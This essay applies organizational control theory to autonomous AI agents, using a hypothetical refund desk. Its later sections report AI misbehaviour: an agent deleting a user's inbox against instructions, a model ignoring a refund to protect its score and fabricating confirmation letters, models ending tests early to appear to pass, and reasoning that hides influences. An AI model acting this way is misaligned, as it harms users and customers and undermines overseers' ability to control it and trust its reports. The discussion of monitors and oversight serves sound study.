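# Limits of rules and direct supervision when algorithms run continuously and on their own

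## What organizational control is and what bureaucracy needs to work

Organizational control is the set of mechanisms managers use to move an organization towards its objectives. Organizations need these mechanisms because their members only partly share those objectives. Large organizations usually rely on bureaucratic control, which combines explicit rules, close surveillance and superiors whose authority the staff accept. Much of the surveillance is direct supervision, in which a person with the power to correct work watches it as it happens or approves it step by step. Companies have begun to give some of their work to software that acts around the clock without asking anyone first. Whether rules and supervision still work in these cases depends on the conditions that made them effective with people, which organization theorists described long before such software existed.

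### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, began with the parts distribution division of a major company, where he had spent two years. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, 3 of them managers, and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses that stored those items and shipped them to customers employed about 1,400 people, about 150 of them managers. Judging the price and quality of so many goods looks like the harder job, and Ouchi wanted to know why it took so few people.

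His answer was that the buyers could rely on a market. A buyer sent a description of the part to three or four manufacturers, asked each for a price, considered what he knew of their honesty and past performance, and ordered from one of them. He did not have to check whether the supplier was efficient, because competition between bidders had already lowered the price. His manager's job was also easy because she could judge his decisions by a single criterion, low cost, without following how he reached them.

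The warehouse was a simple example of bureaucratic control. A foreman walked the floor and watched the pickers, who fetched items, and the packers, who checked and boxed them. He asked workers why they were doing a job in a particular way, moved them to other jobs, and confronted troublemakers. At the end of the day, he compared his impressions with a record of each worker's output. He could demand only what the written rules allowed, and everyone knew those rules by heart.

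The headcounts illustrate the contrast but do not measure it, because most of the 1,400 warehouse employees carried and packed goods, which buyers never do. Managers also made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing department (14 per cent) than of the warehouses (11 per cent). The buyers were under bureaucratic control too, since they had employment contracts, took orders, and worked under a strict ban on gifts from suppliers. The example still shows how much less supervisors have to check when they can use prices to judge part of the work.

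Ouchi's third mechanism, the clan, works through shared values that people acquire by long socialization. A warehouse manager finds it hard to supervise foremen by rules, because their work is subtler than a picker's. If he promotes only workers who already care about the firm's objectives, he can supervise them less closely. Hospitals rely on shared values on a larger scale, because it is hard to tell how much one nurse or doctor contributed to a recovery. The medical professions therefore train recruits for years in values as well as skills.

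Each mechanism has social and informational requirements. A market needs prices and a norm of reciprocity, which is the expectation that the whole community, not only the victim, will punish a cheat. A bureaucracy replaces prices with rules and adds a second social requirement, legitimate authority. In exchange for pay, employees let their superiors direct and monitor them within certain limits. Because written rules never cover every case, a bureaucracy also needs someone whose decisions people will accept. A clan needs reciprocity, legitimate authority, and shared values and beliefs, and its information is held in traditions and stories that a newcomer may take years to learn. Bureaucracy needs less social agreement than a clan and less exact information than a market, and it survives high staff turnover. Ouchi saw it as unattractive but able to work in almost any setting.

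A year later, *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) turned these requirements into conditions based on performance ambiguity, which is how hard it is to tell what a person has contributed, and goal incongruence, which is how far that person's aims differ from the employer's. Markets can work despite very different aims if contributions are easy to see, while clans need shared aims but can work when contributions are hard to see. Bureaucracies can work with moderate levels of both ambiguity and incongruence. The 10,000 workers of a steel mill could in principle sell their services to one another, but steelmaking is so integrated that nobody could put a fair price on one worker's part, so the mill employs and supervises them. If tasks become even more ambiguous, bureaucracy fails too, because any standard a superior applies will be arbitrary.

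### The steps of bureaucratic control

A price shows a buyer how one offer compares with others, but a rule is only a standard. To use a rule, a manager must observe some actual performance, assign a value to it, and compare that value with the rule (Ouchi, 1979). Bureaucratic control also requires setting the rule beforehand and correcting the work afterward, which makes five steps in all.

In the warehouse, the rule might be that each box must match its order and that a packer must finish a certain number of boxes a day. When the foreman sees a packer running behind, he has to work out why, since a packer can be slow because he is careless or because the shelves are empty. Only then can he compare the performance with the standard and respond with an instruction, a reprimand or a different job. This takes administrative time, and more of it when the rule is about quality ("pack with care")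 than when it is a number.

Each step also depends on certain conditions. The foreman can observe only what happens in front of him, and he can judge it only if he understands the job. His corrections work only if the packer accepts them. They must also come in time. Ouchi did not list this last condition, perhaps because it is so easily met in a warehouse, where a badly packed box is usually still in the building when the foreman finds it.

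Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, a review of research on algorithms in the workplace, divide the same activity more coarsely into direction, evaluation and discipline, following a scheme that Richard Edwards published in 1979. Bureaucracies direct people through job descriptions, checklists and scripts. They evaluate them through a supervisor's observation and through metrics, and they discipline them with promotions, better pay or dismissal. Correction in a bureaucracy is therefore partly a matter of incentives. A foreman can reprimand a worker to get a faulty box fixed, but the prospect of promotion or dismissal is supposed to make workers careful with the boxes that the foreman never sees.

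### When managers can measure what they want

Ouchi pointed out in 1979 that bureaucratic and market control both assume managers can measure, with reasonable precision, the performance they desire. He thought there were essentially two things to measure, behaviour and output. Behaviour control judges work by whether people took the right steps, and output control judges it by its measured results. For behaviour control, managers must be able to see the steps and also know which ones lead to the desired result, which Ouchi called knowledge of the transformation process. He distinguished four situations, based on whether managers have this knowledge and whether they can measure outputs, and gave an example of each.

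| | Managers know which steps lead to the result | Managers do not know which steps lead to the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs are measurable** | Apollo programme: behaviour control or output control | Women's fashion boutique: output control |
| **Outputs are not measurable** | Tin-can plant: behaviour control | Research laboratory: clan control |

In the tin-can plant, the engineers understand production perfectly, so if someone watches the employees and machines and every step conforms to the specification, the cans will be good whether or not anybody inspects them. (Cans are easy to inspect, so the example better shows why process knowledge can be sufficient than why outputs might be unmeasurable.) In the boutique, no one can write down what makes a successful dress buyer, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin, stock turnover and markdowns on stock left at the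 end of the season. A superior who monitors these results instead of the steps and orders changes is still exercising bureaucratic control.

NASA could use either method for the moon landings. It could specify each stage of the flight, and it could easily tell whether the capsule had returned. An organization with both options would ordinarily choose the cheaper one. But with output control, NASA would learn of a failure only after it had happened, and losing even one capsule was unacceptable, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. The seriousness of a possible error can therefore determine which method an organization uses, even when measurement is not a problem.

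The corporate research laboratory has neither option. No rules of conduct lead reliably to a discovery, and the value of a discovery may take ten, twenty or fifty years to show. The company relies instead on selecting people whose long schooling has taught them to want the right things, and on seminars, conferences and publications that maintain those values. According to Ouchi, organizations in general can either search for people who fit their needs or take people who do not and pay for a system to instruct and monitor them. Selecting and training people before the work begins, so that they need less monitoring, is called input control.

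Ouchi expected a control system built on unreliable measures to do more harm than good, because it will tend to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour.

### Algorithms as supervisors and as workers

Kellogg and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a computer-programmed procedure that turns input data into a desired output. The term covers everything from a formula for postage to a system that learns from millions of records. "AI agent" is a narrower term for a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the French data protection authority, CNIL, notes that no definition is universally accepted. Most definitions include the capacity to act. The one from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adds that an agent works within assigned permissions and constraints, which are roughly comparable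 to a job description.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on agent design, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and ranks it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, while a simple one that runs unsupervised calculations in the background all day has a great deal. Continuous autonomous operation means that a system acts without pause and without waiting for a person to decide on each action. A night shift of clerks can provide the continuity, but combining it with a worker that does not stop to ask for decisions is new.

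An incident from February 2026 shows how the combination can undermine supervision. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had tested an agent on a trial inbox for weeks before giving it access to her real one. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent then lost her instruction to pause and ask for confirmation, and deleted the entire inbox. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. She had given the agent a rule and had full authority to intervene, but it deleted emails before she could do so.

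Most research on algorithms and organizational control covers a different case, in which the algorithm supervises workers. Kellogg and colleagues found that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, to evaluate them by recording and rating, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding. In one warehouse they describe, handheld scanners recorded when workers were late or searched in the wrong bin, computed a score for each worker, and alerted a manager when the score stayed low. The software took over the foreman's work of observing, evaluating and comparing workers, but a manager still had to correct them. Ride-hailing platforms automated correction too, by deactivating drivers whose ratings fell too low.

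This section is about algorithms that do work and that somebody has to control. This can overlap with algorithms managing people, since someone ought to answer for the actions of a program that dismisses drivers. Researchers have largely divided the subject differently. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Managing with AI* (2025), Luis Hillebrand's review of the literature found one body of work on people who manage with the help of AI and another on people whom AI manages. Algorithms that need a manager don't fit very well into either.

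The word "control" also means different things in these cases. Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish managerial control, which constrains what other people do, from control over a system, which a person has when she understands what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. A foreman needs both, but he already has much of the understanding because he knows from experience how a person picks and packs. Grote and colleagues argue that when systems learn from data, even their developers can only partly see how they work or predict what they will do.

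### A refund desk with forty agents

Suppose that a retailer hands its refund requests to 40 AI agents. The task is realistic, since *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists issuing refunds among the things that business agents can do. Each agent settles 30 requests an hour, so together they settle 1,200 an hour and, since they never stop, 28,800 a day. For each request, an agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the delivery record, applies the refund policy, and then pays or refuses.

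Most of this work is in the same category as the tin-can plant's. If a customer sends a photograph of a kettle that arrived broken last week, the retailer knows the steps to a correct refund. It confirms the order, the date and the damage, then pays back the price. Results are harder to judge. The retailer can count refunds and add up the money, but it can't tell from either figure whether a particular customer deserved to be paid. Ouchi's table therefore points to behaviour control, with written rules and someone to check that the agents follow them.

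Some requests belong elsewhere in the table. When a customer reports that a parcel never came but the courier's record shows a delivery, no known series of steps reliably separates an honest customer from a dishonest one, and the company may never learn the truth. This case belongs beside the research laboratory. A refund that the policy does not require, paid to keep a regular customer, is closer to the boutique, because there is no known procedure for it but the customer's later purchases give some indication of whether the money was well spent.

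The social side of Ouchi's framework fits less well. The agents earn no wages, so they haven't agreed to give up autonomy for pay, and promotion can't motivate them. Their obedience depends on how developers trained the underlying model and on the permissions the retailer has set. This also benefits the retailer, because a manager of software can largely disregard a problem Ouchi warned about, that close monitoring offends employees and leaves them merely compliant, so they need even closer monitoring.

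Behaviour control can reasonably be applied to a machine, since Ouchi's observer in the tin-can plant watched machines as well as people. An engineer can specify all of a can press's work by specifying the one motion it repeats. A refund agent, however, chooses its actions anew for each request, and the retailer can check those choices against its policy only where the policy determines how to handle the request.

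## Written rules and the cases they leave open

Even a long refund policy can leave some requests unsettled, because its author can't foresee every case. For example, the buyer and the recipient of a gift might both ask for the money back. Ouchi thought that an organization could cope by writing a fairly small set of rules to cover 90 per cent of events and relying on superiors to settle the other 10 per cent. He gave these figures only as a rough illustration. The arrangement depends on employees accepting authority.

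Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, had explained this acceptance a generation earlier by comparing an employment contract with a sales contract. In a sales contract, the parties settle beforehand what the buyer will get. In an employment contract, the worker lets the employer choose later from a range of tasks. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes the passage in which Simon writes that a boss has authority if the worker lets the boss select one pattern of behaviour from all those the worker could follow, including the tasks, the pace and the accuracy. The worker will generally do so only if the selected pattern lies within a certain subset, the worker's "area of acceptance". For example, a packer will let the foreman move him to another aisle but won't paint the foreman's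 house. Ronald Coase had made a similar point in 1937, writing that employees agree to obey an entrepreneur "within certain limits".

An employer has the advantage of being able to decide later what work she needs done. A warehouse manager who doesn't know in January which jobs will need doing in June could try to buy every possible job under a separate contract, or she could hire a packer and decide in June. Her authority over the packer replaces rules that would have been expensive or impossible to write.

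But orders do not cover every case that the rules leave open. Simon (1991) pointed out in *Organizations and Markets* that the acceptance of orders cannot explain why employees do more than the minimum or show initiative. Clerks settle many unusual cases sensibly without asking anyone, and their superiors never hear of them. An AI agent may also settle unusual cases without asking, but the retailer has much less experience with how agents do this than with how people do.

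### A tenth of 1,200 requests

If the policy settles 90 per cent of the refund requests, the other 10 per cent come to 120 exceptions an hour. A person who spends five minutes on each can settle 12 an hour, so ten people must always be on duty. That takes 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 employees on 40-hour weeks, without cover for illness or holidays. Even ten on duty would be too few in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with no slack cannot catch up after a busy hour.

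The agents still save a great deal of labour, since 100 people would have to be on duty at a time if staff spent five minutes on every request. But if the retailer doubles the number of requests its agents handle, it must also double the staff who handle exceptions. The result also depends on Ouchi's round number, since two people would be enough if 2 per cent of requests were exceptions.

This arithmetic assumes that the agents recognize exceptions. If a clause has two reasonable readings, an agent can pick one and pay without anyone in authority seeing the case. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for retail agents, uses a real policy that is spread over several documents and whose clauses allow more than one valid interpretation. The policy scores 11.89 on a scale of reading difficulty, compared with 7.94 to 9.55 for the policies in earlier benchmarks. Those earlier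 policies were mostly short, clean and written for the test, so good results on them may overstate how well agents handle companies' actual rules.

Companies often have not written their rules down in one place. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a simulated operations lead at an online retailer hires a developer to write the policy for a customer-support agent. Instead of a rulebook, the developer receives transcripts of approved cases, old emails and slide decks. A few of the rules exist only in the client's head, and the documents contradict each other on some other points.

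An agent can break even a complete and clear rule if it cannot see the facts the rule depends on. Suppose the retailer forbids refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, but records the investigations in a system that the agents cannot open. An agent could follow every step it knows and still break the rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built tests of this kind in eight categories, ran them on five leading models, and reviewed all 600 records of what the models did. A checker with access to the relevant company data substantially outperformed one that examined only the content passing through. The retailer needs to connect its systems, because rewording the policy will not give agents the missing information.

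### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The obvious remedy for gaps in rules is to write more rules. A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, sets a minimum number of different responses those rules must provide. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presented it as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D (the disturbance), picks a row. The other, R (the regulator), sees the row and picks a column, which determines the outcome. R tries to keep the outcomes the same, or at least within an acceptable set, whatever D does.

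Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column. So if R gives the same response to two different disturbances, the results will differ. If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and D tries every row, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes will occur however well R plays.

Suppose that customers present 1,000 kinds of situation and a policy allows 20 responses. Each response has to serve 50 situations on average, so at least one serves 50 or more. By assumption these all end differently, which means at least 50 kinds of outcome. Ashby measured variety by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

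$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Here $V_D$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V_R$ the variety of the regulator's responses, and $V_O$ the variety of the outcomes. If the disturbances are fixed, only more variety in the responses can lower the minimum variety of the outcomes, which is the law of requisite variety. Ashby stressed that the law follows from how a table can be arranged and does not depend on experiment, so no new device can overturn it.

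The law may not apply to a refund desk, because its assumption about columns is often false there. A full refund for a broken kettle and one for a broken toaster are the same outcome. Ashby extended the law to such cases. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum becomes $V_D - \log k - V_R$. In the example, the minimum falls from 50 kinds of outcome to 5 if *k* is 10, and to 1 if *k* is 50. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, therefore reject the popular stronger claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. For example, a bacterium has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet it still finds food and avoids poisons.

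The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not whether they are acceptable. Since 50 kinds of outcome may all be acceptable, the law is not proof that a policy with 20 responses will fail. It is useful because it draws attention to the policy author's assumption that many situations can share a response without harm. This assumption holds fairly well for broken goods but not for missing parcels, where the same refund compensates an honest customer and rewards a dishonest one. Someone then needs a wider choice of responses. In a bureaucracy that is the superior, who can telephone the courier or offer to send a replacement.

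AI agents can respond in more ways than a fixed program, which helps them with unusual customers but also gives the retailer more behavior to regulate. An agent with access to payments, email and order records can combine them in far more ways than a rule-writer can list. The retailer can instead limit what the agents are able to do, for example by giving them a refund tool that pays only the original card and never more than the order's price. This takes less work than writing hundreds of rules, but it also prevents some sensible responses to odd requests.

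### When the rule is code

A written rule has no effect until somebody observes the work, compares it with the rule and corrects it, but a rule in code can work without these steps. Aneesh, in *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, gives the example of a bank teller who cannot type an address into the field for a phone number because the software rejects it. The bank does not have to order her to fill in the form properly or punish her for failing to. Aneesh calls this "algocracy", the rule of the algorithm, and argues that it works whether or not workers accept its authority as legitimate, since they have no other way to do the job. He drew on about 100 interviews with programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India, although his argument is mainly theoretical. His later *Global Labor* (2009) applies the concept to Indian workers doing online projects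 for American corporations, which had no direct bureaucratic control over them.

On this view, software could perfect bureaucracy. The sociologist Max Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine, and thought it worked better the more completely it kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. In *Digital Weberianism*, Muellerleile and Robertson (2017) argue that computing has continued Weber's programme in a less visible form, with code replacing rules and algorithms replacing procedures. They say an algorithm treats everyone by the same procedure and is relatively hard for the rich or powerful to corrupt. Their account of these strengths is more persuasive because they are critics of this development.

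Code also avoids a weakness of hierarchies, in which orders change as people pass them on. In an example from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 90 per cent of instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95 per cent of those reach the worker intact, so the worker receives only 85.5 per cent of the original instructions unchanged. A retailer can copy one policy file to 40 agents word for word.

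Recent work on AI agents supports part of this case. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a program that sits between agents and their tools and blocks any action that breaks a coded rule, such as a requirement to verify the customer's identity first. In customer-service tests, the program improved compliance without lowering the agents' success at their tasks. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that fixed code could enforce 74 per cent of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, often with a simple check on the values an agent sends to a tool. A language model had written one of the three policies, so the figure may not apply to real companies. A program can block refunds above the order's price without understanding the customer's message,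 and preset limits on automated trading rest on the same principle.

The guarantee covers only the rules that somebody has put into such a program. A rule in an agent's written instructions is just text that influences the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts and recommends them for guidance but not for enforcement. One reason is that the same request can lead to different sequences of actions on different runs, as Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) note in *Redrawing the AI Map*. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) measured this inconsistency in airline, retail and telecom service tasks with GPT 5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. On average, the agent succeeded in all four attempts at only 42 per cent of tasks. A system that turned the policy into a workflow and guided the agent through it raised this to 62 per cent. A newer model would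 probably do better, but a fixed program that succeeds once will succeed every time on the same input.

Open-ended work is also harder to put into code. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that a substantial share of company policy concerns process, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a booking or answered an offer of insurance. Checking an amount is easy, but checking consent usually means interpreting a conversation. Designers can make some of these rules easy to check by having the customer press a button, but that doesn't work for a rule like "be generous with loyal customers".

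Rules can also be wrong. Suppose the retailer allows returns within 30 days, and a programmer counts the days from the order instead of the delivery. A clerk who saw that a customer's right to return a sofa had expired before the sofa arrived would probably ask someone. A coded check would wrongly refuse every such request, or 576 a day if they made up 2 per cent of the total. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into fixed checks, warns that an enforcement layer without judgment "will execute these defects exactly as written". Weber conceded that bureaucracy makes it harder to handle each case on its merits, and later sociologists found that informal practices could be more efficient than strictly following the rules.

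Coding the rules takes effort, too. One team wrote 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records but coded only 23 of them by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that an automatic translator covered more of the same policy. But translation cannot supply a rule that nobody wrote, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that an executable policy may still be incomplete. It recommends measuring how many of the rules the tests exercise, altering rules on purpose to see whether the tests detect the change, and having outsiders write some of the scenarios.

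Code can therefore outperform a human clerk in the most mechanical part of bureaucracy, where cases are stable and the program is fixed, as with a cap on payments. The problem of exceptions remains roughly as Ouchi described it, but replacing a clerk with a simple check removes a person who could notice that a rule makes no sense.

### How rules loosen in use

People also change rules once they have to work under them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works largely by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Under manual review, it asks the user for permission to run a command unless a rule already allows it. Users can write these rules themselves, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests without asking.

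Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026. Five per cent allowed any command outright, and another 43 per cent had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger, so a rule that allows Python allows nearly everything. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

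Anthropic does not say whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. On the first reading, almost everyone who wrote a rule had a very broad one, and on the second, about half did. The figures come from an article defending a new default setting, and they measure what users permitted, not what damage followed. A broad rule may be reasonable on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it.

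Rules loosen because a narrow rule leaves many exceptions, and each one interrupts the user, who approves nearly all of them. Users face these interruptions every day but may never experience a disaster. In the new default, called auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews commands instead of the user. Users' narrow rules still apply before the classifier does, but the software sets aside any rule broad enough to let commands bypass the classifier entirely.

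The refund desk would be under the same pressure. Its ten overworked employees might decide that the agents should pay any unclear claim under 50 dollars. If this removed half the exceptions, five people could do the work of ten. The number of exceptions would fall as if the policy had improved, until customers discovered that a claim for 49 dollars always succeeds. To know whether its rules are improving, a retailer has to look at the cases that no longer reach its staff.

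### Rule debt

A permission rule is stored in a settings file, where people can find it, but many other rules for agents end up in prompts that nobody keeps track of. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when an organization's decision rules move out of its formal information systems and into agents' instructions or workflows that nobody governs. The name follows "technical debt", the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts.

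In November, a supervisor at the refund desk might add a line telling the agents to accept a courier's photograph as proof of delivery. In December, a colleague might ask them to be lenient until the holidays are over. By March, both people have moved to other jobs and the agents are still being lenient. Neither instruction has an owner, a version history or a test. Nobody has compared the instructions with the official refund policy or checked whether the agents' behaviour has drifted.

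Older business software did much of this work without anyone thinking of it as governance. To change the refund limit in a payment system, an employee typically needed permission, and the system kept a log. Hydari and Muzaffar expect rule debt to be worst where a company lets an outside agent platform carry out its rules, remains responsible for the decisions, and has nobody in charge of the rules. They also predict that some companies will return to more integrated systems once they see the problems rule debt causes. Their paper develops a theory and illustrates it with examples but does not measure how much rule debt companies have.

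Offices have always run on unwritten rules, and a prompt is easier to find and correct than a habit in a clerk's head, so rule debt is more manageable than the name suggests. But a clerk's habit affects only the cases she handles, and she can explain it if someone asks. A forgotten line in a shared prompt affects 28,800 requests a day, and the person who knew the reason for it may have left.

A company whose rules have built up unmanaged has to find them, give each one an owner, track versions, test them and reconcile them with its official policy. Some companies prefer to have fewer rules to maintain. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic, and no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. A classifier now decides which commands to allow, and its decisions are harder to predict than those based on a list anyone could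 read.

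## What a supervisor can learn by watching an algorithm

A supervisor can tell whether agents follow the rules only by observing their work. Software makes this easier in one respect, because it can record every message an agent opens, every database it queries and every payment it sends, while a clerk leaves only a few notes on a request. But "observable behaviour" covers three things: a record of what a worker did, an understanding of why, and knowledge that such steps lead to good results. A foreman who knows the job gets much of all three from one look at a packer. With an algorithm, a supervisor can have a better record but understand less about why it took those steps and know less about whether they lead to good results.

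### A correct log with a wrong reason

Suppose a customer asks for a refund because her 40-dollar kettle arrived broken, and she attaches a photograph. The log shows that the agent read her message, found the order, confirmed that the courier had delivered it six days earlier, opened the photograph, cited the clause on damaged goods and paid 40 dollars to the original card. The kettle was in fact broken, every step matches the policy, and an auditor would approve the refund.

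Suppose also that the photograph did not affect the agent's decision. The agent opened the file because its instructions required it, but it paid because the message contained the words "arrived broken", which had appeared in nearly every valid claim in its training data. The next customer who writes "arrived broken" will also get a refund, even if the attached picture shows an intact kettle, and the log will look the same.

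A supervisor could expose the error by running the request again with a different photograph. This is another advantage of software over a clerk, who would remember the first request. But she would have to suspect the photograph first, and nothing in the log would give her a reason to. She would have as much reason to test the customer's name or the time of day. She would also have to repeat each test several times, because an agent can act differently on two runs of the same request.

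The error also undermines the retailer's knowledge of which steps lead to a correct refund. A clerk who opens a photograph of an intact kettle notices that it is intact. The policy's author relied on this without writing it down, so the steps worked partly because people carried them out. An agent can carry out the same visible steps without that judgment. The retailer then has less reason to think the steps work, even though it has better proof than ever that they took place.

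### What information about behaviour costs

Ouchi's table largely takes as given whether a manager can measure behaviour or results. Kathleen Eisenhardt, in *Control: Organizational and Economic Approaches* (1985) and *Agency Theory: An Assessment and Review* (1989), treated information about behaviour as something an organization can buy. Agency theory, which comes from economics, deals with a principal who hires someone with different aims and cannot fully see what that person does. Economists call the hired person the agent, but this section uses "worker" to avoid confusion with software.

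The principal can pay to find out what the worker does, through reports, budgets or an extra layer of managers, and reward the right behaviour, typically with a salary. Or she can reward results, for example with a commission on sales, and let the worker choose the steps. Rewarding results is costly because they depend partly on luck. A shop assistant on commission earns less in a week of bad weather, and if she dislikes that risk, she will want higher average pay. Eisenhardt tested the theory on shops choosing between salary and commission for their sales staff, and found that salaries were more common where managers could specify the job more fully in advance.

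A simplified version of the comparison separates two costs that agency theory usually treats as one. Let $r$ be the cost of recording behaviour, $i$ the cost of interpreting the record, $m$ the cost of measuring results, and $p$ the extra pay a worker demands for bearing risk. Watching behaviour is then the cheaper option if

$$r + i < m + p$$

A foreman finds it hard to separate $r$ from $i$, because he sees the idle packer and the empty shelf at the same moment. Software reduces $r$ almost to zero. It also removes $p$, since refund agents earn no wages and need no compensation for bad luck. (Some of $p$ returns if the retailer hires an outside company to run the agents and pays it only for correct refunds.) The choice then depends mostly on whether it costs more to interpret a log or to check whether the refund was right.

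At the refund desk, both take a lot of staff time. If a person needs three minutes to read and judge a log, 1,200 logs an hour would keep 60 people reading at all times, compared with the 100 who could settle every request by hand. More detailed logs do not reduce that number and may increase it, because they take longer to read. Two employees could read one log in a hundred, which takes about 14 hours a day, but they would probably approve the kettle refund if they saw it.

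Agency theory predicts that organizations with better information will manage by behaviour instead of results. This is reasonable if the information lets a supervisor know what the worker is doing and whether it is right. A supervisor does not get that knowledge from an archive of 28,800 logs a day that nobody has interpreted, even if the logs cost little to collect.

### Why the reasons are hard to find

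Interpretation is difficult partly because of how learning systems work. Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh (2018), in *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm*, call the problem "black-boxed performance". It is partly due to secrecy, since companies protect their search and recommendation algorithms as trade secrets. Even with access, only a small class of specialists could understand so much code. But learning systems would be opaque even without secrecy, because their results come from numerical weights that training adjusts as it processes data, rather than from instructions somebody wrote beforehand. Even the developers of a simple, readable program may be unable to explain how it reached a particular result.

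When Occupy Wall Street activists accused Twitter of keeping the movement off its list of trending topics, the company's engineers denied any censorship. They could explain the code they had written, but not why the movement had failed to trend. A retailer could be in the same position even if its contract gave it full access to its supplier's code, because the supplier cannot disclose a reason it does not know.

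Opacity can also be useful, because people find it harder to game a system they don't understand. Faraj and colleagues weigh this benefit against cases in which someone is owed an explanation, such as a defendant whom an algorithm helped convict. A customer whose claim was refused has a similar but milder complaint.

Researchers can now look for reasons inside a model. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 200 code-checking tasks to DeepSeek-14B, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity while the model reread its own analysis. The probes detected whether the analysis contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability, with scores between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However,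 classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading.

The researchers then suppressed the internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This suggests that the signal influenced some verdicts, but it doesn't fully explain any of them. The experiment also required specialists and an open model, and most companies that buy agents have neither.

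### Reading a model's written reasoning

A supervisor can find reasons more easily in the chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer or act. If the refund agent had written that it would pay because the customer used the words "arrived broken", a supervisor could have found the error by reading one sentence.

Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals why it acted as it did. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs a test called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon received a refund request for a defective item and concluded in its written reasoning that it should ignore the customer, because paying would reduce its balance and therefore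 its score. A supervisor who saw only a log of its actions would have found an unanswered message, which could have been an oversight. Argon also fabricated confirmation letters during the test, so a retailer should take its records from its own mail and payment systems, not from an agent's account of what it did.

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it behaved well for a bad reason. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage in which the model rejects tampering with a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A record of the model's actions alone would show that it left the compiler alone, but not that its restraint might depend on expecting publicity.

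In OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 per cent of the cases where the model cheated by ending software tests early so that they appeared to pass. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that the figure rose to 95 per cent when the monitor could also read the model's reasoning.

But a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models on questions that came with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often gave false justifications.

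Both models are now old, and omitting a hint is different from lying about it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The low percentages may therefore exaggerate how misleading the reasoning was, but a supervisor still cannot rule out an influence just because the text omits it.

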